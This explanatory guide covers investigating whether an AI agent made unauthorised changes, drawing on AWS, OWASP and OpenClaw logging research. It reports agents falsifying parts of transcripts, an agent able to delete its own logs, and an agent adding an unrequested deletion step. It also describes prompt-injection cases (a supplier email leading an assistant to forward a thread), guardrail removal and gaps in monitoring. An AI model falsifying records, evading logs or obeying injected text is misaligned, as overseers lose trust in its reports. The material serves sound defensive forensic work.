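# How to investigate whether an AI agent made unauthorised changes or called unauthorised functions

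## What an agent is and what the investigator has to find out

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop. The model's output causes an action, the result comes back as new text, and the model uses that text to produce its next output. A tool is a function that runs at the agent's request, such as sending an email, querying a database or executing a shell command. The ability to change resources or act on someone's behalf is called agency, and it distinguishes agents from chatbots that only answer questions.

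When an agent sends an unwanted message or deletes a record somebody needed, the cause is harder to investigate than with most software, because an agent's next action depends on the text it has read and not only on its code. That text may come from its user, the company that set it up, a web page or a stranger's email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the component that chooses an action, the person who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. An investigator who has only found an unwanted email in the outbox has examined only the service that received the request.

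### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, says that "the model never runs anything on its own." Other software carries out the actions, mainly the harness, which is the program that offers the model tools, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

Suppose an employee tells an office assistant to email Priya the notes from this morning's meeting. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides such an exchange into five steps, and its sample code includes a `send_email` function that takes a recipient and a body. With that function the steps run like this:

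1. The harness sends the model the employee's message together with a list of tool descriptions. The entry for `send_email` gives the name, a line on what the function is for, and the arguments it takes. The model receives this description and never the code behind it.
2. The model returns a tool call, a piece of structured text that holds an identifier, the name `send_email`, Priya's address and the text of the message. No email exists yet.
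3. The harness reads the name and the arguments out of the call and runs the matching function. The function contacts the mail service under an execution identity: the account, role or token by which the service recognises the caller. The service checks what that identity may do. It has no view of the employee's request.
4. The harness puts the service's reply into a message that carries the same identifier and sends it to the model, along with the conversation so far.
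5. The model returns a closing text ("I've sent the notes to Priya") or a further tool call, in which case the harness goes round again.

Between the second step and the third, a harness can discard the call, hold it until a person approves it, or change the arguments. The closing text is based on whatever string the harness passed back, so it is weak evidence that an email was sent. If the mail service is Amazon's Simple Email Service (SES), it returns an "Unauthorized" error when the execution identity lacks permission to send, according to the support pages of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. SES issues a message identifier when it accepts a message, but according to AWS's *SendEmail*, it can accept a message without sending it, for example when an attachment contains a virus. "The agent sent the email" may therefore mean that the model returned a call, that the service accepted a message,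 or that the service sent it. An investigator should decide which of these the evidence supports before writing that sentence.

A tool call does not prove that the model chose the action. OpenAI lets developers force a call to a named function, in which case the developer chose the function and the model only filled in the arguments. The application may also supply some of the arguments. OpenAI advises developers to use code to supply values they already know, and gives the example of a refund function that takes no order number from the model because the application adds it. If such a system refunds the wrong order, the application is the first place to look. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* notes that when a call is invalid or lacks a required argument, Claude will retry two or three times with corrections. A run of near-identical failed calls may therefore look like persistence against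 a barrier when the only problem is a missing argument.

Sometimes the model's provider runs the software that carries out actions. Anthropic, for example, runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and a single request from the customer's application can set off several searches or code runs before any response comes back. The model still only proposes these actions, but the provider carries them out instead of the customer's harness, so the investigator needs to know early which company ran which tool.

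### The AWS method and its "agency" element

In 2024 the AWS Customer Incident Response Team, which helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents, published *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads*. It adds seven elements to the company's general incident guide: access, infrastructure changes, AI changes, data store changes, invocation (the model's prompts and responses), private data, and agency. Most of these cover what somebody did to the application or the data around it, while agency covers the application's own actions on anything else.

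The agency element has two steps. The investigator first determines whether the application could invoke other functions. AWS's list of questions includes whether the application's resources can start computing services in the organisation or have the authority to make changes. The investigator then looks for unauthorised changes and calls to unauthorised functions. This order makes sense because the first step shows which systems to search, and an application that can only display text doesn't need the second step.

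AWS illustrates the method with an invented incident. An intruder finds credentials in a public code repository, enters a company's cloud account, removes the guardrails from its AI application and uploads false data to its knowledge base. For the agency element, AWS supposes that the application's code ran under a role with full access to Amazon's email service (SES), although it did not need that access. The intruder could then prompt the application to send spam on its users' behalf.

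This last route does not depend on the stolen credentials. Anyone who could give the application a suitable prompt might use it, because the application's role held the permission to send. AWS notes that in the log entries for such calls, the source address and calling software fields both refer to the AI service, for instance as `bedrock.amazonaws.com`. An investigator can learn from these entries which application made the call, but must look elsewhere to find out who prompted it.

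### Confused deputies, prompt injection and excessive agency

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own legitimate permissions to serve someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident behind the name, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, and staff had given it permission to write to that directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the company's billing information.

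Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. He also noted that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody granted the licence. Investigators of agents might keep in mind that no component had malfunctioned on the day. The spam-sending application in AWS's example is in the same position as the compiler, because it has permission to send mail and acts on a prompt from someone who does not.

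Agents are vulnerable to a form of this that the compiler was not. Many applications feed instructions and data to the model together, so the model may treat text an attacker controls as a trusted instruction, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* explains. This is usually called prompt injection, though definitions vary. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, requires an adversary who crafts the prompt. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from an open-source security community, covers prompts that alter a model's behaviour in unintended ways, including text that is invisible to human readers. Definitions usually include both direct injection, where the attacker types into the chat, and indirect injection, where the text is in an email or a web page.

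A narrower meaning works better for an investigation: text in material the agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. A person who types a harmful order into the chat is a user giving an instruction, so the investigator has to find out what that person was entitled to order. A line in a supplier's email, by contrast, comes from someone with no authority to instruct the agent. The text need not be malicious, since a colleague's note to human readers ("please forward this to the whole team") might set off the same action.

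Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content exploits the user's authority. That describes the typical attack well, but either problem can occur without the other. If a tool that should read only the requesting employee's documents connects through an account that can open everyone's, an employee may ask for a colleague's file and get it. This is a confused deputy without any injected text. An injected line that only spoils a summary, on the other hand, is prompt injection but doesn't exploit anyone's permissions.

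OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, whatever caused the model to malfunction. It traces the vulnerability to too much functionality, too much permission (such as an account that can open everybody's files) or too much autonomy, and often to more than one of these. In its example, a personal assistant needs to read incoming mail to summarise it, but the developer has chosen a plugin that can also send mail. A malicious email induces the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The attack would have failed with a plugin that could not send mail, a read-only permission at the mail service, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. An investigator can report as separate findings that the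 agent had the function, that its identity had the permission, and that no person had to approve the call.

AWS describes excessive agency rather differently from OWASP, as too much autonomy or decision-making power, with choices that diverge from what most people would consider beneficial. Its email example fits OWASP's account better, because the application had too many permissions.

References to OWASP's entry on excessive agency need care because its number has changed with each edition. AWS cites it as LLM08, the number on OWASP's *LLM08*. In the 2025 list it became LLM06, and LLM08 was reassigned to weaknesses in vector databases. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August, with excessive agency third, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, now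 describes it as more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary. The three root causes carry over from 2025, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary of the changes by the security-testing firm Citadelo.

### Four questions

AWS's second step, the search for unauthorised changes, combines two questions that need different evidence. Records of the affected system can often establish whether a change happened. Whether it was authorised depends on the agent's mandate, which is what the person or organisation entitled to instruct the agent asked or allowed it to do, including any limits or withdrawals of permission. AWS places the search for causes, such as prompt injection, under a separate element, invocation. The investigator therefore has to find out, in order, what the agent could do, what it did, whether it was entitled to do it, and what led it to act.

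The answers vary independently. For example, suppose an employee tells the office assistant to draft a reply to a supplier but not to send it until she has read it. The assistant's execution identity can read and send mail but cannot delete it. Four possible outcomes follow.

| What happens | Could it? | What did it do? | Was it entitled to? | What led it to act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
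| The assistant sends the draft at once | Yes | Sent an email | No, she had reserved the decision | The model's error, or a harness that cut off the end of her message |
| It tries to delete the supplier's old emails | No | Made a call that failed | No, nobody had asked for it | A clean-up step that the model added |
| She approves the draft, but an administrator has meanwhile removed the permission to send | No | Made a call that failed | Yes, under her instruction | Her instruction |
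| The supplier's email contains a line telling the assistant to forward the thread to an outside address, and it does | Yes | Forwarded the thread | No | Prompt injection |

The agent sent the premature reply using a valid identity and a valid permission, and the call succeeded, so nothing in the mail service's records would show that the reply was wrong. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which determines whether the caller may do this particular thing. They warn that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request. Here, an investigator can see that the agent lacked that authority only by reading what the employee wrote.

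Both failed calls ended in a permission error and left every email where it was, but in one the assistant was attempting a deletion that nobody wanted, and in the other it was trying to send a reply that its user had approved. An investigator who searches only for altered resources will miss both calls, and one who counts every permission error as an attempted breach will wrongly accuse the assistant over the reply. The attempted deletion still belongs in the findings, because it shows what the agent would have done with a wider permission, which someone may be about to grant.

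Excessive agency, though prominent on the OWASP list, describes only what an agent could do. An assistant may hold an unnecessary send permission for a year and never use it. When something has gone wrong, that permission will usually be part of the explanation but not all of it. The thread was forwarded only because it contained the supplier's line, the agent's identity could send, and the harness didn't require approval before sending.

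Evidence of what led the agent to act is also the easiest to lose if a company hasn't prepared for an investigation. In AWS's fictional incident, the company had not turned on logging of prompts and responses, which is off by default in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, so the responder could not recover the prompts. The responder could still establish that the application's role had full access to the mail service, and could look for the calls it made there.

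## The records an agent leaves

A single turn of an agent's loop can leave traces in up to five places. The model service may log the text it received and returned. The harness may keep a transcript of the session and a separate runtime log of its own operation. An identity system may record which account or token made a call, and the mail server or database that receives the call may record it too. Several of these records exist only if somebody switched them on, and some are kept for only a day, so an investigator needs to know early which ones to expect.

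In the supplier email example from the previous section, the mail server's log could show that a thread went to an outside address and which account sent it. The line that led the agent to forward the thread would appear only in a record of what the model had read.

Most of the examples below come from two systems, OpenClaw and Amazon Bedrock. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) catalogued the files it leaves on disk. They believe theirs is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. Amazon Bedrock runs the model in the cloud, and the evidence comes mainly from optional prompt logs and from CloudTrail, the AWS service that records what users, roles and services do in an account.

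| Record | What it shows | What it cannot show | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invocation log | The text the model received and returned, including its tool calls | Whether a tool really ran | Off by default in Bedrock; once on, it depends on the customer's storage settings |
| Transcript | Messages, tool calls and results, plus any reasoning text the provider released | The complete text the model received | OpenClaw keeps it on disk and only renames it when someone deletes the session |
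| Harness runtime log | When runs and tool calls started and ended; sometimes the tools on offer | Which session a list of tools belonged to, except by closeness in time | 24 hours in OpenClaw |
| Identity and token logs | The account, role or token behind a call | The person or text that prompted it | 90 days in CloudTrail's default history |
| Receiving-system log | The request that arrived, its time and any error | Why the agent made the request | 90 days by default for administrative actions in AWS; reads and writes of stored data leave no CloudTrail entry unless the customer turns them on |

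### Invocation logs

The harness sends the conversation so far with every request, so one entry in an invocation log can show everything the model was given when it produced a tool call: the developer's instructions, the user's message, the supplier's email and the results of earlier calls. The tool call is in the response. The entry doesn't show whether the harness then ran the call, and a result in the next request shows only what the harness reported back.

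This logging was still off by default in Bedrock in September 2026, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Once it is on, each entry gives the time, the model, the role that made the request, the full request and response, and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in each. The setting applies to a single AWS Region (a geographical group of data centres), so a company may have logged every prompt in one Region and none in another.

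Logs can also be missing large requests and responses. Bedrock includes a request or response in the log entry only if it is no larger than 100 KB, and puts anything bigger in a separate file in S3, Amazon's file storage. If a company sends its logs only to CloudWatch, AWS's log-search service, and names no S3 location, there is no supported place for these larger texts. An agent's requests grow with every turn, so the last calls of a long session are the most likely to be missing. With Converse, one of the operations for calling a model, Bedrock logs images and documents only if the customer has enabled both S3 delivery and image logging.

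Without invocation logging, an investigator still has CloudTrail. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* shows a sample entry for a model call, which contains the user's name and access key, the time, the network address, the calling software and the name of the model. The entry doesn't include the prompt, and its response field is empty. An investigator can use such entries to establish when an application called a model and under which identity, but not what anyone asked it.

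When the application streams its responses, CloudTrail adds a second entry with the token counts after the stream ends. In AWS's example, a request of 18,694 tokens produced a response of 356. The counts can give a rough idea of how much text the model read, which helps if the text itself is gone. An investigator could mistake the two entries for separate calls, because they have the same event name, identity and source address, and only the event type distinguishes them. A trail (a CloudTrail setting that delivers entries to long-term storage) may hold four entries for one streamed call if the customer has also turned on data events.

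By default, CloudTrail leaves out calls to Bedrock's managed agents. AWS classes these calls as data events, a category for high-volume operations on or inside a resource, and charges extra to log them. Ordinary model calls are logged by default because AWS classes them as management events, which cover the administration of resources. AWS's incident-response method lists `InvokeAgent` among the event names to look for, but a responder who finds none should check the trail's settings before concluding that nobody called an agent.

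The gap is wider for applications that use Bedrock's `bedrock-mantle` address, which accepts requests in the formats of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own services. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classifies all model calls there as data events, and invocation logging does not capture them. An application on default settings can therefore run an agent through this address without leaving a record of its prompts or a CloudTrail entry for its model calls. Even with data events on, a search that filters on the older service name, `bedrock.amazonaws.com`, will miss these calls. An investigator should check the application's code or configuration to see which address it used before drawing conclusions from an empty log. If it used `bedrock-mantle`, the harness's transcript may be the customer's only copy of the conversation.

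### Transcripts

Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. They read its source code to learn where it might store data, then carried out a series of actions, from installing the agent to conversing with it, and took an image of the whole disk after each one. A script compared each image with the one before and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed.

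The session transcript was the most detailed file. OpenClaw records each tool call there as a pair of entries. The first holds the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The second repeats the identifier and adds the output, the time and an error flag, and for shell commands it may also include the duration and exit code. If the second entry is missing, the call may never have run, or the harness may have crashed before writing it.

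Two features of these transcripts could lead an investigator to blame the wrong person. First, a transcript can contain more than the user saw. With Google's Gemini models, for instance, OpenClaw sends the user only the text marked as final and withholds the reasoning and the details of tool calls, so a deletion in the transcript doesn't prove that the user knew about it. Second, OpenClaw can start temporary helper agents called subagents, and the task that the main agent gives a subagent appears in the subagent's transcript under the role "user". An investigator may therefore mistake an instruction written by a model for one written by a person.

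Gruber and Hilgert sort all the artefacts they found into five groups, which they call planes:

- **Reasoning and cognition:** the reasoning text in the transcript, and any change of model during a session.
- **Identity and configuration:** the settings file and its backups, the files that define the agent's persona and limits, and its credentials.
- **Knowledge and recall:** daily memory notes, a profile of the user, and a searchable index of the agent's memory.
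- **Communication:** messages to and from the agent, attachments, and the settings of each messaging channel.
- **Actions and effects:** the paired tool calls and results, the history of scheduled tasks, and the register of subagents.

A transcript contributes to several groups. The grouping is most useful as a checklist of places to look, because OpenClaw does not always act the same way. In the experiments, when asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file of jobs that it reviews periodically. An investigator who checks only scheduled tasks will miss some reminders. Configuration files and folder layouts, however, stayed the same from run to run.

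OpenClaw does not store the full context the model received for each response. It assembles that context each time from the conversation, memory notes, workspace files and tool descriptions. A report in the session index may list the files included and their lengths, but it can be missing or cover only the latest state. Gruber and Hilgert suggest rebuilding older versions of a file from the transcript, which records what the agent read and wrote. This does not work if the user edited the file directly. In a long session, OpenClaw may also replace earlier conversation with a summary, and the transcript marks where this happened. An invocation log, if one exists, largely solves the problem of missing context because it contains the request as the model service received it.

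How much of a model's reasoning an investigator can read depends on the model's provider. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning text it receives, and some models supply theirs in full. For the current Claude and Gemini models, Gruber and Hilgert found summaries, along with encrypted data that an investigator cannot read. They thought the Gemini 2.5 Flash summaries were insightful and comprehensive, but they also cite evidence that reasoning models often leave out the cues that shaped their answers.

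These findings may not all carry over to other agents. The study covered one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system. It examined only the disk, not working memory or network traffic, and did not test how long the files survive. Gruber and Hilgert compared their five groups with the published results of two other forensic studies, and every AI-specific artefact fitted one of the groups. But the study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, had recovered no reasoning text and no structured record of tool calls. Its investigators had not looked for reasoning text, and AutoGen had deprecated its runtime logging. OpenClaw keeps a detailed transcript because its developers chose to, and an investigator shouldn't assume that another harness has one.

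### Runtime logs

OpenClaw writes a log of its own operation, separate from the transcript, to the system's temporary folder, usually one file per day. It deletes log files more than 24 hours old whenever the logging component starts or its settings change, so an investigator who restarts OpenClaw may delete the log. Copying the disk before restarting is safer.

These short-lived files sometimes hold evidence that is hard to find elsewhere. Gruber and Hilgert found entries listing the tools that OpenClaw offered the model in a particular run, which helps show what the agent could do. The entries don't name the session, but they usually appear just after a run starts, so investigators can often use the timing to match them to a session. The log also records the start and end of each tool call, with the same identifier that the transcript uses. A call that appears in the log but not in the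 transcript may be a sign of tampering.

OpenClaw keeps its other records for different lengths of time. Deleting a session removes it from the index but leaves the transcript in place, under a new name that includes the time of deletion. Old copies of the settings file carry the date of their last change, so an investigator can estimate which settings applied at the time of an incident. By default, entries in the register of subagents become due for removal 60 minutes after OpenClaw creates them, and some settings remove them as soon as the subagent finishes.

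### Identity and token logs

An execution identity usually belongs to an application, so a log of identities tends to lead to software before a person. The `userIdentity` field in each CloudTrail entry shows whether a request used the account owner's credentials, a named user's, or temporary credentials for a role, and whether another AWS service made it. Entries for requests to the `bedrock-mantle` address also show whether the caller presented a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it.

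Suppose forty employees use the office assistant, which calls AWS under a single role. CloudTrail will attribute all of their requests to that role. Two fields in Bedrock's invocation log can help to separate the requests if the developer has put an identifier for the employee's session in either one. The first is the session name, which AWS attaches to the role when software takes it on, and the second is a set of optional labels that the application can send with each request. If every session has the same name and the labels are empty, the investigator will have to match the request times against the application's own sign-in records. AWS fills in every field in the entry except the labels, which are only as reliable as the application that supplies them.

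Some assistants keep better evidence of who sent a message. OpenClaw stores each Telegram message with the time and the sender's name, handle and account number. These details identify the account, but someone other than its owner may have sent the message.

Sometimes nobody knows which identities an agent had. Saul (2025), who heads AWS's incident response team, warns in the slides *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories responders rely on. He gives no figures for how often this happens. A company can easily check for this problem before an incident by listing each agent's accounts and tokens and naming a person responsible for each.

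### Receiving-system logs

The system that an agent acts on provides the best evidence that something changed, because its log is independent of the harness. In AWS this log is again CloudTrail, which here records the call to a server, database or mail service. An entry contains the service, the action, the request's parameters, the time it completed and, if it failed, an error code. Refused calls can therefore appear too, so an investigator may find an attempt to delete emails even when every email is still in place.

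When an AI service makes a call, its name appears in the source-address and user-agent (calling software) fields, as in AWS's spam example. For calls from AWS services, the source address is a domain name instead of a numerical address, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. Some calls that AWS originates carry only the label "AWS Internal" and a number. Neither field distinguishes between two applications that both run on Bedrock, so an investigator needs the role in `userIdentity` to tell them apart.

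An agent may have made a call even if the log entry doesn't name an AI service. Many harnesses run on a company's own server and call AWS through a standard programming library. By AWS's definitions, the entry for such a call should contain the server's address and the library's name, as it would for an ordinary script. An investigator who searches only for `bedrock.amazonaws.com` would miss these calls. Searching for the agent's execution identity is more reliable if nothing else uses that identity.

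CloudTrail also omits the request parameters entirely if they exceed 100 KB. It leaves the response field empty for operations that only read data, so an entry may show that an agent queried a resource but not what the query returned.

By default, an AWS account has a record of the past 90 days of events, which AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes as unalterable. It covers only management events, and reading or writing a file in S3 is a data event, so an agent that overwrites a contract stored there leaves no trace in this history. The history is also separate for each account and Region, and a search can filter on only one attribute besides the time range. A company that needs more than this has to set up a trail or a searchable event store before the incident.

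### A common format for agent records

A shared vocabulary for these many separate records would save investigators a lot of work. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data software emits about its own operation, is developing one for AI. It builds on spans, each of which describes one operation, such as calling a model or running a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation and the model. Under these conventions, software should fill in most of the agent and conversation fields whenever it has the information.

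The conventions make recording the input messages and the developer's instructions opt-in, so a product can follow them fully and record no prompts. An investigator with only these spans could see which conversation an agent ran in and which model it used, but could not read the supplier's email. A company may also keep only a sample of its spans to save money, so a missing span is weak evidence that the operation didn't happen.

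Even the field names are not settled. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository, and it no longer maintains the old pages. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the conventions were still at the "Development" stage and had no official release as of 21 August. Under the earlier text, existing products should also keep emitting older versions by default, so two products in the same company may label the same fact differently. The field for the model's provider contains the software's best guess, which can be wrong when one company's service passes requests to another company's model.

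### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as one, while an assistant that just sends email and books rooms generally would not. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These must include events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but the article does not mention prompts or tool calls. Article 19 requires the provider, broadly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

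These duties do not apply yet. The amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates. Once the duties apply, a deployer that relies on CloudTrail's default history will have logs for only half the required minimum period.

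### A minimum set, and what it costs in privacy

Saul reports that AWS's customers tend to lack the evidence specific to AI, including prompts and responses, model version histories and traces of agents' decisions. Companies can't recover most of this afterwards. A company that wants to be able to answer the four questions from the previous section should keep at least these records:

1. The full request and response for every model call, including the tool descriptions and the model's exact version.
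2. Every tool call and its result under a shared identifier, with any approval, refusal or change of arguments by a person or the harness.
3. Dated copies of the agent's settings, instructions and permissions.
4. The execution identity for each call, and an identifier for the person or scheduled task that started the session.
5. The logs of every system the agent can change, including data events where the agent can write to stored files.

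Saul advises checking that records are kept for at least the mean time a company takes to detect an incident. That minimum is too short for incidents that take longer than average to detect. If a company detects most incidents within a week but some only after five months, the mean might be a month, and keeping records for only that long would leave it without records of the incidents that went unnoticed longest. The longest plausible detection time is a better guide, at least for records that take little storage, such as identities, settings and tool names.

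Prompts are harder to justify keeping, mostly because of privacy. AWS acknowledges that an organisation may decide against invocation logging for privacy or legal reasons, since users may type sensitive information and the log must then be protected too. An agent's prompts can also contain information from people who aren't its users. An office assistant that reads an inbox sends the model emails from suppliers, job applicants and relatives, none of whom chose to use it, and a full invocation log copies those emails into another store. Because every request repeats the conversation, the log may contain the same email a dozen times.

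AWS recommends strict limits on who can read the logs, and masking, which hides sensitive values. Masking can also hide evidence, such as the address to which the assistant forwarded the supplier's thread. To reduce this conflict between privacy and evidence, a company can keep the full text for a shorter period than the other records, under separate access controls, and preserve the relevant sessions as soon as someone reports a problem. After the full text expires, the remaining records could still show that the assistant forwarded the thread and under which identity, but probably not the line in the supplier's email that led it to do so.

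## Whether the records can be trusted

Even a company that keeps every record on that list may find that one of its logs is wrong or incomplete. Someone may have altered or removed an entry, or the logging software may never have recorded the action. Cryptography can expose alterations and removals if the company set it up properly beforehand, but it can't reveal an action that never reached the log. An investigator has to look for that action in another record.

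*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) separates integrity from completeness. A log has integrity if nobody has changed or removed its entries, and it is complete if it recorded everything it should have. The two are easy to confuse when a vendor offers a cryptographically signed log as an audit trail. The signature protects what the log contains, but it doesn't show whether the log left anything out.

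### Records within the agent's reach

An agent's transcript is often stored on the same machine as its tools, under the same user account, as OpenClaw's is. If the agent can run shell commands, it can probably edit or delete its own transcript. It might do this without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting its logs when asked to free up disk space. An attacker who has taken control of the agent would have a stronger reason to alter or delete the records. Surapani and colleagues report that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logging that agent systems cannot tamper with.

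*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. The falsifications were all small in scale. An investigator should look for evidence outside the transcript to confirm every action that matters to the finding, but should not discard a whole transcript because of one false passage.

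An agent's own account of what it did is weaker evidence than its transcript. When someone asks an agent whether it forwarded a supplier's email thread, the model writes a new answer from whatever text the harness sends it, which may no longer include the relevant part of the conversation. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of who can check the records that harnesses write, found that most of what examiners cited from an independent log was the agent's own words. A secure log can prove that the agent produced those words, but not that they are true. An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead, for example if it mentions a file nobody had thought to open.

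A mail server's log is stronger evidence than a log the agent can edit, because the agent can add to it only by sending mail and, if permissions are set sensibly, cannot remove anything from it. A record is also more trustworthy if software creates it when the event happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that says software should do this and not reconstruct the record at the end of the task.

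### What a hash chain can detect

A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect later changes to its entries. Most designs for agents do this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can in practice find a second text that gives it too. SHA-256 is a common choice. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

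`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || i || m_i)`

Here H is the hash function, i is the entry's number, m_i is its content, and the two bars mean that the parts are joined end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0, and the log stores each hash beside its entry. Suppose the office assistant's log of the supplier incident has five entries:

| i | Content (m_i) | What h_i covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The employee asks for a summary of the supplier's thread | h_0, 1, m_1 |
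| 2 | The assistant reads the thread | h_1, 2, m_2 |
| 3 | The assistant calls `send_email` to forward the thread to an outside address | h_2, 3, m_3 |
| 4 | The mail service accepts the message | h_3, 4, m_4 |
| 5 | The assistant returns the summary | h_4, 5, m_5 |

Someone now edits entry 3 to replace the outside address with a colleague's. A checker recomputes the hash of entry 3, gets a value that differs from the stored h_3, and reports a break. The editor could overwrite h_3 with the new value, but the logger calculated h_4 from the old h_3, so the break would move to entry 4. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute h_3, h_4 and h_5. Deleting only entry 3 causes a similar break and leaves a gap in the numbering.

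Deleting entries 3, 4 and 5 together is easier to hide. The two remaining entries form a valid chain that ends with the assistant reading the thread, and nothing in it shows that later entries existed. If the company has stored a copy of h_5 somewhere else, a checker can see that the log should end with that value but doesn't.

That outside copy is also the only protection against someone who can rewrite the whole log. The formula contains no secret, so anyone with write access can change entry 3, recompute every later hash and leave a chain that passes all its checks. The new final hash will differ from the original h_5, but only someone who holds the original can tell. Storing the latest hash out of reach is usually called anchoring. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) lists four ways to do it: an external signature, a trusted timestamp, storage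 that allows no overwriting, and publication in a transparency log (a public log that outsiders can check). The paper's acceptance test requires that missing entries at the end of a log be detectable even without anchoring. A hash chain alone fails this test, so the log would need some other protected record of where it ended.

An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. If the company stores the latest hash once an hour, an intruder can rewrite up to an hour of entries and the log will still match the stored hash. Similarly, if the log is signed with a key kept on the same machine, an intruder who obtains the key can sign the rewritten version.

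None of this helps if the assistant forwarded the thread through a tool that the logger doesn't cover. The log would contain only the request, the reading of the thread and the summary, numbered 1 to 3. The numbers would have no gap and every hash would be correct, including the anchored one, because both cover only the events that reached the logger. A hash chain also can't detect an entry that was already false when the logger received it.

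### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against an anchored hash at the end of a chain means recomputing every link in between. A Merkle tree reduces this work. The logger hashes each entry in a batch, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. The company anchors only the root. To prove that entry 3 belongs to a batch of eight, it supplies the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for the pair formed by entries 1 and 2, and one for the group formed by entries 5 to 8. The checker recomputes the root from these and compares it with the anchored one. For a batch of a million entries, the proof needs about twenty hashes.

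Proof that a single entry was in the original log is useful when the log contains many people's correspondence. The company can give an outside investigator the entry that forwarded the supplier's thread, along with this proof, and keep the other employees' emails private.

### Four recent designs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five things that an after-the-fact audit needs. An auditor must be able to recover each relevant action (action recoverability); see the phases around it, such as retries and approvals (lifecycle coverage); decide from the record whether it complied with a stated policy (policy checkability); trace who or what was responsible (responsibility attribution); and trust that nobody has changed the record (evidence integrity). The other four depend on evidence integrity, because a log that looks complete is of little use if somebody could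 have edited it unnoticed.

Evidence integrity was also one of the two most neglected dimensions in their survey of existing work. Only two of the approaches they examined kept tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. One of these, a hash-chained audit trail by Ojewale and colleagues, records events in a model's development and deployment, such as the start of fine-tuning, but not an agent's tool calls.

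Nian and colleagues grade integrity on a four-level scale: no protection, append-only storage, hash chaining, and digital signatures. The scale is a reasonable first check on a product, although it has no separate level for anchoring. Even for a product at the top level, an investigator should find out where the latest hash and the signing key were stored at the time of the incident.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) places a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway commits a hash-chained entry to an append-only store before it lets an action run, and refuses the action if it cannot reach the store. An agent therefore can't act first and lose the record in a crash, but a logging failure stops its work. Because the entry is written before the action, it cannot contain the outcome. For example, it can show that the gateway allowed an email, but the investigator has to check the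 mail server to find out whether the email was sent. Muruaga acknowledges that the hash chain alone cannot reveal whether entries are missing from the end of the log, and recommends storing the latest hash independently as well as using append-only storage.

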